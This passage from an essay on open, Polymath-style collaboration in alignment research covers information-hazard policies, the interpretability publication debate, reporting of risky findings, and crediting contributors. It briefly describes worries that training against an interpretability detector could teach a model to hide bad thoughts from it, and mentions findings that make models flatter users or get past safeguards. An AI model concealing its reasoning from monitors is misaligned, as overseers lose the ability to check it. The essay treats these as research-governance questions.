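MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts and could not tell which of them would also help people build more capable AI. Its post compares interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so you know how large the rounding error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Someone with a new theory of alignment might not know for years which of the two it resembled.

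MIRI's researchers also reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to work out the consequences of an idea before mentioning it. Polymath's politeness about bad ideas doesn't help people who are afraid to post an idea because it might be good enough to be dangerous.

MIRI expected secrecy to give it fewer chances to try out new researchers, reduce outside criticism and make its work harder for donors to judge. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the main secret project had "largely failed". Nate Soares, the executive director, did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Openness might not have saved the project, but because MIRI described the work only in outline, other researchers couldn't learn which attempts to avoid, whereas readers of the Polymath wiki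 could.

Conjecture, an alignment company, set out more detailed rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). Some of its staff came from EleutherAI, an open research community where they had trouble containing hazardous findings. Conjecture classes each project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only certain groups may know about a private one. The chief executive, Connor Leahy, has access to everything and settles doubtful cases. Anyone can ask to start a project in secret, and Leahy normally has to agree. Before a private project becomes public, all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must consent.

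Conjecture's policy covers only information that could speed up AI development, such as code that trains networks faster. It even covers the company's interest in a published technique, since revealing that interest could draw attention to the technique.

Conjecture also calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is only 21 per cent. By the same reasoning, the 199 people who commented on Polymath8 would have about a 14 per cent chance of keeping a secret, even if each were 99 per cent reliable.

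MIRI has since made policy and communications its main focus, and it now wants governments worldwide to restrict some research. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes. Article VIII would restrict research that brings AI closer to superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to enforce, but other research would remain legal. States could not conduct or share prohibited research, or allow it within their borders. If they adopted the draft, someone who posted a much cheaper way to train general-purpose models might be breaking the law.

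### The dispute over interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a trained network do. Alignment researchers hope to use it to check whether a system is honest without relying on its answers, but developers might use the same knowledge to build more capable systems. Some people thought this had happened with H3, a new language model design that drew on interpretability research. According to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, their concern helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023).

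There is little evidence of harm so far. One passage in the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* mentions advances credited to interpretability, but none known to have improved the leading models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defines interpretability more broadly and credits studies of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to each other, with many fundamental improvements.

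Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that interpretability has done little harm because it doesn't work very well yet. They think that as it becomes more useful for alignment, it will probably also become more able to speed up AI development. One researcher they consulted, Lucius, thinks that reliably detecting deception may require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand. Anyone who understood them that well could probably improve them a lot. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend showing the riskier work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

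Soares would prefer a large community whose members share everything with one another, keep it from outsiders and promise not to use it to make AI more capable. Members could collaborate much as in Polymath, but occasional participants would have to be admitted before they could read anything.

By 2026 the argument had moved from whether to publish interpretability research to whether to do some of it at all. The company Goodfire had proposed using a model's internals to guide its training. Critics in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* feared that training a model to avoid bad thoughts picked up by a detector would teach it to have them where the detector misses them. Researchers would then lose a test they had hoped to use on finished models.

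Critics warn that using model internals in training may damage the tools for checking models. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, by the leader of a Google DeepMind team, replies that nobody knows how often this would happen and that researchers should find out. The post also argues that companies would find the methods too awkward to adopt soon. One commenter thought companies could add the simplest version in a few days, and another expected them to use anything that worked until somebody proved it harmful. If the critics are right, a published method could be hazardous even if it makes no model more capable, because companies that use it may damage their checking tools.

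### Reasons to publish

Withholding a result leaves fewer readers to find mistakes in it, and alignment research already gets too little checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers and found that none cited an independent test of its central claim. The sample is small, so the true share of papers that cite such a test could be as high as 28 per cent. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre) argues that companies' own testers, however good, struggle to cover the huge range of possible flaws in general-purpose AI. If outsiders keep quiet about a weakness in a safety method, companies may keep relying on that method.

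Secrecy also slows a small field. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that publishing helps interpretability researchers much more than it helps people making AI more capable, because there are far fewer interpretability researchers. Another comment compared interpretability tools to cars and software libraries, which improved because thousands of people used them, complained and made small changes. Its author would accept AI capabilities arriving six months earlier if, within five years, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. People who expect one great insight to solve interpretability see less to lose by keeping the work private.

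Most results carry little risk. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told Hobbhahn and Chan that newcomers without a mentor worry far too much about this, since a first project probably won't produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough. Stephen Casper, another researcher they asked, said that methods for making models easier to interpret often make them less capable.

Even Bostrom thinks that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it didn't exist, because ignorance can be more dangerous than knowledge. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. A researcher who cites safety as the reason for withholding a weak result avoids criticism of it, whatever the real motive.

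A host should normally let people post. But, as Hobbhahn and Chan argue, a few decisions probably account for most of the harm and benefit, and five harmless posts are little evidence that a major one will be harmless too. A host needs a way to handle the rare post that may be harmful without slowing down everyone else.

### One finding and four ways to handle it

The host of a project should say in advance which few kinds of finding to keep off the thread. Otherwise, someone who has commented only once or twice and finds a new way to make a model misbehave has to decide alone whether to post it. They can simply post a method that makes a small research model flatter its users, but one that gets a widely used model to help with something dangerous may be unsafe to post.

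The participant could send the finding to a private reporting address. The host would check it, warn the model's developer and decide what to tell the thread. The developer would decide how to fix it. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, ask developers to support such reporting. The paper they announce there, *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposes standard reports, legal protection for researchers and a shared system for distributing reports, since a flaw in one company's model may also affect other companies' models. Legal protection matters especially to an occasional participant, who may have no employer to pay for a lawyer.

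A participant who reports privately loses the other participants' help and the public proof of having been first. The host can restore some of that proof by posting the participant's name and the date, if the participant agrees. The participant may also wait a long time for a reply if the host has many reports to read, so the host should reserve the private address for serious findings, as curl's maintainers now do.

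With delayed posting, the host publishes a finding once the developer has fixed the flaw, or on a date set in advance, which gives the developer a reason to hurry. By then the discussion may have moved on, and the participant may no longer be around to answer questions. MIRI acknowledged that delay also gives others less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to duplicate it. Delay works best for flaws that a developer can fix, and much less well for discoveries that speed up AI development. Holding every comment for review would be worse, because nobody could reply to a comment until someone had approved it.

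A third possibility is to post the problem publicly and collect the answers privately. The host might ask how often people can get past a particular safeguard, then publish only the success rate. The host decides this before anyone submits, so nobody has to argue about whether each answer is dangerous. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate AI search results, similarly reports measurements that the researchers thought would mainly help defenders, but withholds the templates and tools that would have made manipulation easier. When answers are private, participants can't see what others have tried or why it failed, so they will repeat one another's work, as happened in the ELK contest. The public question may also show attackers where to look for a weakness.

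Under tiered access, a few approved people see the details and everyone else sees a summary. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) recommends something similar for the technical details of an AI system that might be conscious. Navaie proposes four levels for alignment research: full publication, publication with the dangerous parts removed, access for approved outsiders, and delayed release.

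In Navaie's plan, at least three people decide: the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. They have to record who might misuse the finding, how much harm is plausible, what precautions are possible, which level applies and when they will reconsider. They also sign a public notice that they have withheld something, and anyone affected can appeal to a committee of mostly new members. The committee needs a reason to withhold a finding, which suits an open project better than MIRI's approach, where staff needed a reason to publish. However, the procedure is far too slow for anything but a serious finding.

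A participant who reports a risky finding may be shut out of the discussion about it, because committees tend to approve people with a track record. The host could let them in automatically, since they already know the finding. The group should be small, because approval doesn't guarantee good faith. Jia Tan, for example, earned the trust of the xz project before adding a backdoor. Conjecture calculates that five people who are each 99 per cent reliable have a 95 per cent chance of keeping a secret.

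## How small contributions can be credited

Credit rewards participants for their effort, which makes them more likely to return. It also records who had an idea first, though a participant who reports a dangerous finding privately may lose the public proof of having found it first. Credit helps researchers build careers, because hiring and promotion committees look at their publications. It also shows readers who is accountable for mistakes.

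An ordinary paper with two or three authors does all of this fairly well. Small contributions to a large project are harder to credit. Uwe Stroinski's question on Tao's blog led to the solution of the Erdős discrepancy problem, and Tao thanked him in the paper. The thanks recorded where the suggestion came from and presumably pleased Stroinski. But they would count for little with a hiring committee, and nobody would expect Stroinski to answer for an error in Tao's proof.

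### One name for everyone

Gowers suggested a shared pseudonym before any project existed to use it. In a passage from his 2009 post, quoted by Michael Nielsen, he imagined a solution appearing under a name like Polymath, with a footnote linking to the blog and explaining how people had found the solution.

Under the organisers' rules on the polymath blog, participants write the paper together and sign it with a Polymath pseudonym. They thought a pseudonym was the simplest solution because the question of how much each person had contributed "seems impossible to answer with any degree of objectivity". If the results are not substantial enough for a journal, the participants can still agree to post a write-up online.

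The organisers didn't know how to measure differences between people's contributions, and they weren't claiming that everybody had contributed equally. Later attempts at measurement suggest they were right to be doubtful. For instance, somebody who proves the crucial lemma in familiar terms scores low on the innovation index of Gargiulo and colleagues. A pseudonym also avoids setting a threshold for authorship. If ten comments made someone an author, people would have a reason to write ten comments, or to hold back a half-formed idea until it was big enough to count.

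The name on the paper doesn't identify individual contributors, so participants rely on the blog and wiki, which show who posted what and when. They also rely on wiki lists where people report their own participation.

The list for Polymath4, the project on finding large primes, shows how this worked. In early 2011 a referee for the journal *Mathematics of Computation* asked for the participants' names. Tao (2011), in *Polymath4*, announced a sign-up sheet like the one for Polymath1, where people could enter their contact details and grants. He described the usual problem of telling a "main participant" from a "contributor", and left it to each person to choose. The only people he felt safe in adding himself were Ernie Croot, Harald Helfgott and Tao. (Helfgott remarked that it would be truthful, though non-standard, to acknowledge that he had been staying at his parents' at the time.)

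Self-reporting spares the host an awkward judgement. It works if people are honest and roughly agree on what counts as a large contribution. In a small field, other participants would notice an exaggeration. Among strangers, when a place on the list might help someone get a job, a host would want each entry to link to the comments it refers to.

### A journal that wanted real names

The organisers of Polymath4 adopted a pseudonym to avoid deciding who deserved to be an author. *Mathematics of Computation* accepted the paper but not the pseudonym, which would have disrupted its bibliographic system, so the organisers had to choose authors after all. In June 2011 Tao reported that he, Croot and Helfgott would be the primary authors. Gargiulo and colleagues count 63 contributors to the project.

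The participants in Polymath8 kept the pseudonym D.H.J. Polymath for both of their research papers. They also used it for the retrospective, although each section names the person who wrote it.

Journals evidently differ on group authorship, so a host should check with the intended journal before promising it. It would also help to agree at the start on who will be named if the journal insists on individual names, because this is harder to settle once there is a result.

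### What participation did for careers

Pace Nielsen joined Polymath8 before he had tenure, and decided at the outset that his time on the project might not count in his tenure review. Even if the online acknowledgements listed him as a participant, he couldn't tell whether the tenure committee or his colleagues would treat this as co-authorship, because there were too many levels of effort between making a comment and being a full author. He also noted that in other sciences a project manager decides who the authors are, but nobody does this in Polymath.

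Nielsen was happy for D.H.J. Polymath to have all the credit for the second phase, but he considered himself a co-author of that work and wanted to take ownership of his part. He did not consider himself a full participant in the first phase.

James Maynard had no permanent job during the second phase. He knew that hiring committees might give him little credit because they would find it hard to judge what he had contributed. He accepted this partly because the second phase was closely associated with his own earlier paper, and he made an effort to keep other projects going. He advised other junior researchers to consider the risk before joining. A list of his selected publications, *James Maynard*, includes the paper from the second phase and describes it as joint work under a pseudonym. But Maynard already had a breakthrough in his own name and later won a Fields Medal, so his career is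 weak evidence of what happens to someone whose best work is in the comments.

Gergely Harcos, who was already established, received far more attention for his part in Polymath8 than for his other work, although some colleagues had thought nobody should put much effort into a paper published under a pseudonym. For a couple of months, the first thing people asked him about was the latest record. He had joined after learning that his applications for some serious grants would fail, and the project helped him feel useful again. A grant committee would not necessarily recognise that reward.

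Wouter Castryck's discomfort was about responsibility. He called himself a "coauthor", in quotation marks, because he had not grasped every detail of the paper. Emmanuel Kowalski checked it line by line out of a similar sense of responsibility. The project had formally identified him as a participant, so he felt he ought to read the whole text. Naming people can thus improve a paper as well as reward them, but a host can't count on having a participant who checks it this carefully.

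All of these people stayed with the project long enough to write about it. Researchers who kept away because they expected too little credit would have the most important answers, but nobody has surveyed them.

### The complaint of 2017

In October 2017 an academic who signed as "GD" commented on the polymath blog that one of their doctoral students wanted to join a Polymath project, but that they were reluctant to encourage it. GD said that in a recent project, two people had posted a paper online with the same title as the project. The pair had benefited from the public discussion, but nobody else got any credit. The other participants would have been credited if the paper had carried the Polymath name. GD was especially worried about students, who need credit for their work.

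Tao called the situation unfortunate, but thought Polymath could cope with it better than a workshop, where someone might listen to a discussion and use the ideas without attribution. Polymath comments are timestamped, so people can establish who had an idea first. Tao also said that, in his experience, experts who follow a project give its contributors informal recognition even when the paper doesn't list them, and he pointed GD to the testimonies in the retrospective.

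Tao's answer deals well with priority but is less reassuring about careers, because a record helps a student only if somebody reads it. Polymath8 had thousands of posts, and few members of a hiring committee would search them for one applicant's lemma. Informal recognition also depends on how many experts follow the project. Many number theorists followed Polymath8's work on prime gaps, but a specialised alignment project might have a dozen readers.

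The group pseudonym can't prevent what GD described, since outsiders are free to write their own papers. Doing so isn't always wrong. Bartłomiej Siudeja, for example, used ideas from the stalled Polymath7 in his own paper, with permission. A host could make it a rule that anyone who wants to publish from an active thread says so there first, cites the comments they used and offers authorship to the people who wrote them. The host couldn't enforce this rule, but anyone who broke it would find it harder to claim they didn't know about it.

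### Other arrangements

Later projects have tried several other ways to give credit, and none of them does everything.

| Arrangement | Rewards effort | Records who was first | Helps careers | Shows who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group pseudonym and public record | A little | Yes, for anyone who reads the record | Only if somebody vouches for the person | No |
| Named authors with a list of roles | Yes, for those above the threshold | No, unless the project also keeps dated records | Yes | Partly |
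| Authorship for every accepted item | Yes, even for one item | No, unless each item has a name and date | Less as the list grows | Rarely |
| Consortium with a named tier | Yes, but unequally | No | Mostly for the named tier | Possibly the named tier |
| Forum karma | Quickly, even for one comment | Only through the date of the post | Little outside the forum | No |
| Money | Yes | Only if judges trace the idea | A well-known prize can help | No |

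The best-known list of roles is CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy. Its fourteen categories include software, validation, project administration and writing the original draft. Readers can use it to see that someone checked results but didn't design the study. It is less useful for showing how much someone did, because its categories describe kinds of work. "Validation" could mean spotting one mistake or maintaining the checking software for six months.

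The Equational Theories Project, which settled 22 million small questions in algebra, combined these roles with an ordinary author list. Bolan and colleagues list 34 of the more than fifty contributors as authors, in alphabetical order, and thank others in the acknowledgements. A companion document uses the CRediT categories to describe what each author did. Seven of the 34 give no affiliation, so people outside universities and companies could become authors. Pace Nielsen is also on the list, this time under his own name.

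The project's software recorded much of who did what as people worked. Contributors had to claim a task before doing it, and the shared repository stored their changes, so nobody had to work out months later who had written which proof. The host of an alignment project could get the same benefit by using a shared repository for experiments and data, but a conversation about a conceptual argument is harder to divide into tasks.

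Bolan and colleagues also explain why responsibility is difficult at this scale. Mathematical authors normally answer jointly for a whole paper, a principle in the European Mathematical Society's code of practice. That is reasonable when a few colleagues have checked one another's work, but fifty strangers can't do this for millions of statements. They relied on Lean, a proof assistant, for most of the checking, so an author could reasonably share responsibility for a proof they had never read. Contributors to a large paper on whether a model is honest would have no such assurance, so it would make more sense for each to answer for a named part.

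#### Usernames as authors

A person can also receive individual credit without giving a real name. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports on a collaboration that anyone could join. The participants wanted to find the largest number of steps that a five-state Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that follows a small table of rules, can take if it eventually stops. The answer is 47,176,870, and to prove it they had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops.

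About 400 people wrote some 135,000 messages on the project's chat server. The paper names nineteen key contributors, lists their contributions task by task and acknowledges many others. Three of the nineteen appear only under usernames: Iijil, mxdys and savask. mxdys was the main contributor to the final formal proof, which surprised the rest of the project in spring 2024.

Blanchard and colleagues believe that welcoming anonymity helped people feel at ease. Unlike a group pseudonym, a lasting username lets its owner build a reputation and reveal their identity later if they need the credit for a job. Nobody had to trust mxdys, because the proof assistant Coq had checked the proof. But a username is a weaker guarantee for an experiment that others can't easily repeat, since its owner can disappear when someone finds a mistake.

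The project also credited old work and work that the proof did not use. Georgi Georgiev, one of the authors, had published a program in 2003 containing a technique that the participants later simplified and used on most of the difficult machines. Almost all the participants' work from the first two years went into the formal proof, and a separate paper describes the methods that the proof did not use. Someone who rules out an approach, or builds a tool that a better one replaces, can still get credit if the project provides a way to give it.

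#### Authorship for one accepted item

AI researchers have recruited large numbers of people to write test questions by offering them authorship. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, offered co-authorship to people whose tasks it accepted, and its paper has about 450 authors. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 test of 2,500 difficult questions, did the same for individual questions and attracted nearly 1,000 contributors. It also offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

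Co-authorship suits small contributions that people can judge one at a time. A specialist can write one good question in an evening and know in advance what credit they will get for it. But an employer learns very little from a name among a thousand, and most of the co-authors have never seen most of the questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published evidence. To correct a wrong answer, a reader needs to find its author or whoever maintains the test, and a long list of co-authors doesn't identify either.

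AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* has two levels of authorship. Contestants in this Stanford competition, which ran from September to November 2026, wrote programs to predict whether an AI system would answer a given question correctly. Every team that submits an entry joins a consortium listed as an author of the final paper, and the top teams are named separately.

The lower tier requires very little. Programs give a probability between 0 and 1, and their score is the average squared difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. AIMS describes a program that always predicts 0.5 as a complete, valid submission. It scores 0.25 every time, since (1 − 0.5)² and (0 − 0.5)² are both 0.25. A registered team could apparently join the consortium by submitting this program. This is harmless if readers understand that consortium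 authorship means taking part. The teams also could not share code or predictions during the competition, so even the named tier rewards separate work rather than collaboration.

#### Karma and cash

Forums such as LessWrong give people karma, a running score based on other users' votes. Unlike an author list, karma arrives within hours and can reward a single comment. But people vote for many reasons. The Polymath organisers hoped their rating buttons would help latecomers find the breakthroughs. When readers used them just to show what they liked, Tao replaced the thumbs-up and thumbs-down symbols with ticks and crosses. One participant, Richard, also pointed out that nobody can interpret six votes each way on a comment without knowing how many people read it.

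A correction deep in a technical thread may be more useful than a popular summary, even if only three people read it. Karma is therefore a poor basis for deciding who becomes an author or gets permission to change shared code, though it is a reasonable way to thank people.

Money is the most direct reward, and the most useful one to people who can't afford to work for nothing. It can pay for help that would never earn authorship. ARC's community prizes, for example, pay for bug reports. But when there is money to divide, people have a reason to exaggerate what they did, and somebody has to decide how much each contribution was worth.

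### Dividing credit by formula

Economists have a standard formula for dividing credit, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Suppose A has an idea, B turns it into a proof and C checks the proof. The idea and proof together are worth 60, or 100 with C's check, because other people can then rely on them. Any other combination is worth nothing.

The simplest approach would be to credit each person with whatever the project would lose without them. It would lose all 100 without A, all 100 without B, and 40 without C. These credits add up to 240, but there is only 100 to share. Shapley's solution is to consider every order in which the three could join and credit each person with the average amount they add when they join.

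| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 43.3 | 43.3 | 13.3 |

In general, let v(S) be the value of what a group S could produce, and let n be the number of people. Person i's share is the sum, over every group S that doesn't include i, of

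|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Under Shapley's rule, the shares always add up to the total. People who add the same amount to every group get the same share, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. Shapley's is the only rule that has these properties and meets one further technical condition. It also gives C a share for the check, although a check is worthless on its own. Occasional participants often do this kind of work, and an informal division of credit could easily overlook it.

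The formula is easy to cheat. Suppose A opens a second account and posts half of the idea from each, so that both halves seem necessary. With four apparent contributors, C still adds 40 only by arriving last, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so C's share is 10. The other three accounts are all indispensable and split the remaining 90 equally.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uses one account | 43.3 | 43.3 | 13.3 |
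| A uses two accounts | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| A uses ten accounts | 87.9 | 8.8 | 3.3 |

A has done no extra work. The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the list of contributors is wrong, and the formula assumes it is right. A host could check identities before paying out large sums, or judge the idea as a whole and let the accounts that posted it split one share.

The formula also doesn't depend on who was first. Suppose A really is one person, but D posts the same idea a day later. Either of them could have supplied it, so neither is indispensable. They get 13.3 each, while B's share rises to 56.7 and C's to 16.7. Anyone who cares about priority would give A all the credit for the idea and D none. To get that result, the host would have to settle priority first and then leave D out of the calculation.

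The values are even harder to work out. Three people can form only seven groups, while the 199 people who commented on Polymath8 could form about 8 × 10⁵⁹. A computer can estimate the averages from a sample of orders, but someone would still have to say what each sampled group would have achieved without the others. A contest host could remove one component from a scored entry and measure the difference, but nobody can rerun a conversation without the comment that changed its direction.

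A formula can divide a sum fairly, by a particular definition of fairness, once people agree on who took part and what each combination of contributors was worth. It can't settle those two questions, which contributors usually argue about, or decide who should answer for errors. A host with a modest budget would probably do better to ask participants which earlier comments they relied on, publish a draft list with links, and invite corrections before paying anyone.

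### Credit when AI does much of the work

AI has made questions about credit more urgent, as a dispute over a famous mathematics problem showed in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

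By OpenAI's account, its researchers started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. An internal system found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. OpenAI later realised that the rumours were connected with Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The two had used AI models, including OpenAI's, to solve related problems about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

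OpenAI recognised the pair's priority for the version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force, and said it did not intend to claim the Millennium Prize. It wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a firmer denial, saying that Buckmaster's prompts to OpenAI's Codex over the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. Buckmaster criticised OpenAI's conduct, but said he did not know whether it had used their data.

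Both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, according to Quanta Magazine. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the pair the heroes of the story. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their ideas in the usual way, so anyone could see their contribution. Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept theirs private, so outsiders could not easily tell how far they had got by 1 September.

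A Polymath thread would have provided that evidence, but anyone with 10,000 AI agents could also have read it. Gowers expected a public record to make people share their ideas sooner. In 2009 he could assume that one reader could seldom turn a half-formed idea into a quick solution alone, but that assumption is no longer safe. A researcher who posts a promising approach today gets a record of having had it, but someone else may use it to prove the theorem within a week. Occasional participants still have little to lose, because most of them could never have finished the problem themselves. The change is more likely to deter core participants, whom a project can't do without.

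Koukoulopoulos (2026) argues in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* that researchers need publicly funded AI systems with strong guarantees that nobody will reuse their unpublished ideas. He mentions Julia Stadlmann, who worked for two years on the prime-gap record that AI-assisted teams beat within days. Such systems would give an academic group a better chance of finishing what it starts. They would protect private drafts but not a public thread, whose purpose is to share ideas.

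AI also changes which contributions are scarce. In the Shapley example, A's share fell from 43.3 to 13.3 when D could supply the same idea, while the people who did the rest of the work gained. Like D, a model that anyone can use can supply many of the small suggestions a person might make, and increasingly proofs as well. People can still explain what a result means and why anyone would think of it. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a proof that a machine can check from one that mathematicians can understand and use, and argue that a real solution has to be both. On that view, somebody who makes one step of an AI-written proof understandable has helped to solve the problem.

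Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which introduce a new concept only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. Mathematicians don't usually build careers on such work. Sanderson notes that Gowers spent about half his working time for roughly five years editing a book of this kind, and said that winning a Fields Medal had made him freer to do so. Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, admits that his proposal could look self-serving. He also accepts that no software will ever certify a good explanation the way Lean certifies a proof. Committees would have to read the explanations to judge them, and the authors would need to sign their own names.

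Responsibility is simpler to assign. An AI model can't lose its reputation or answer an email about a mistake two years later. If a participant posts a model's work, the project can record which model produced it, but the participant should be responsible for it. Some people will then not post results they don't understand, and others will ask for help understanding them first, which a host should welcome.
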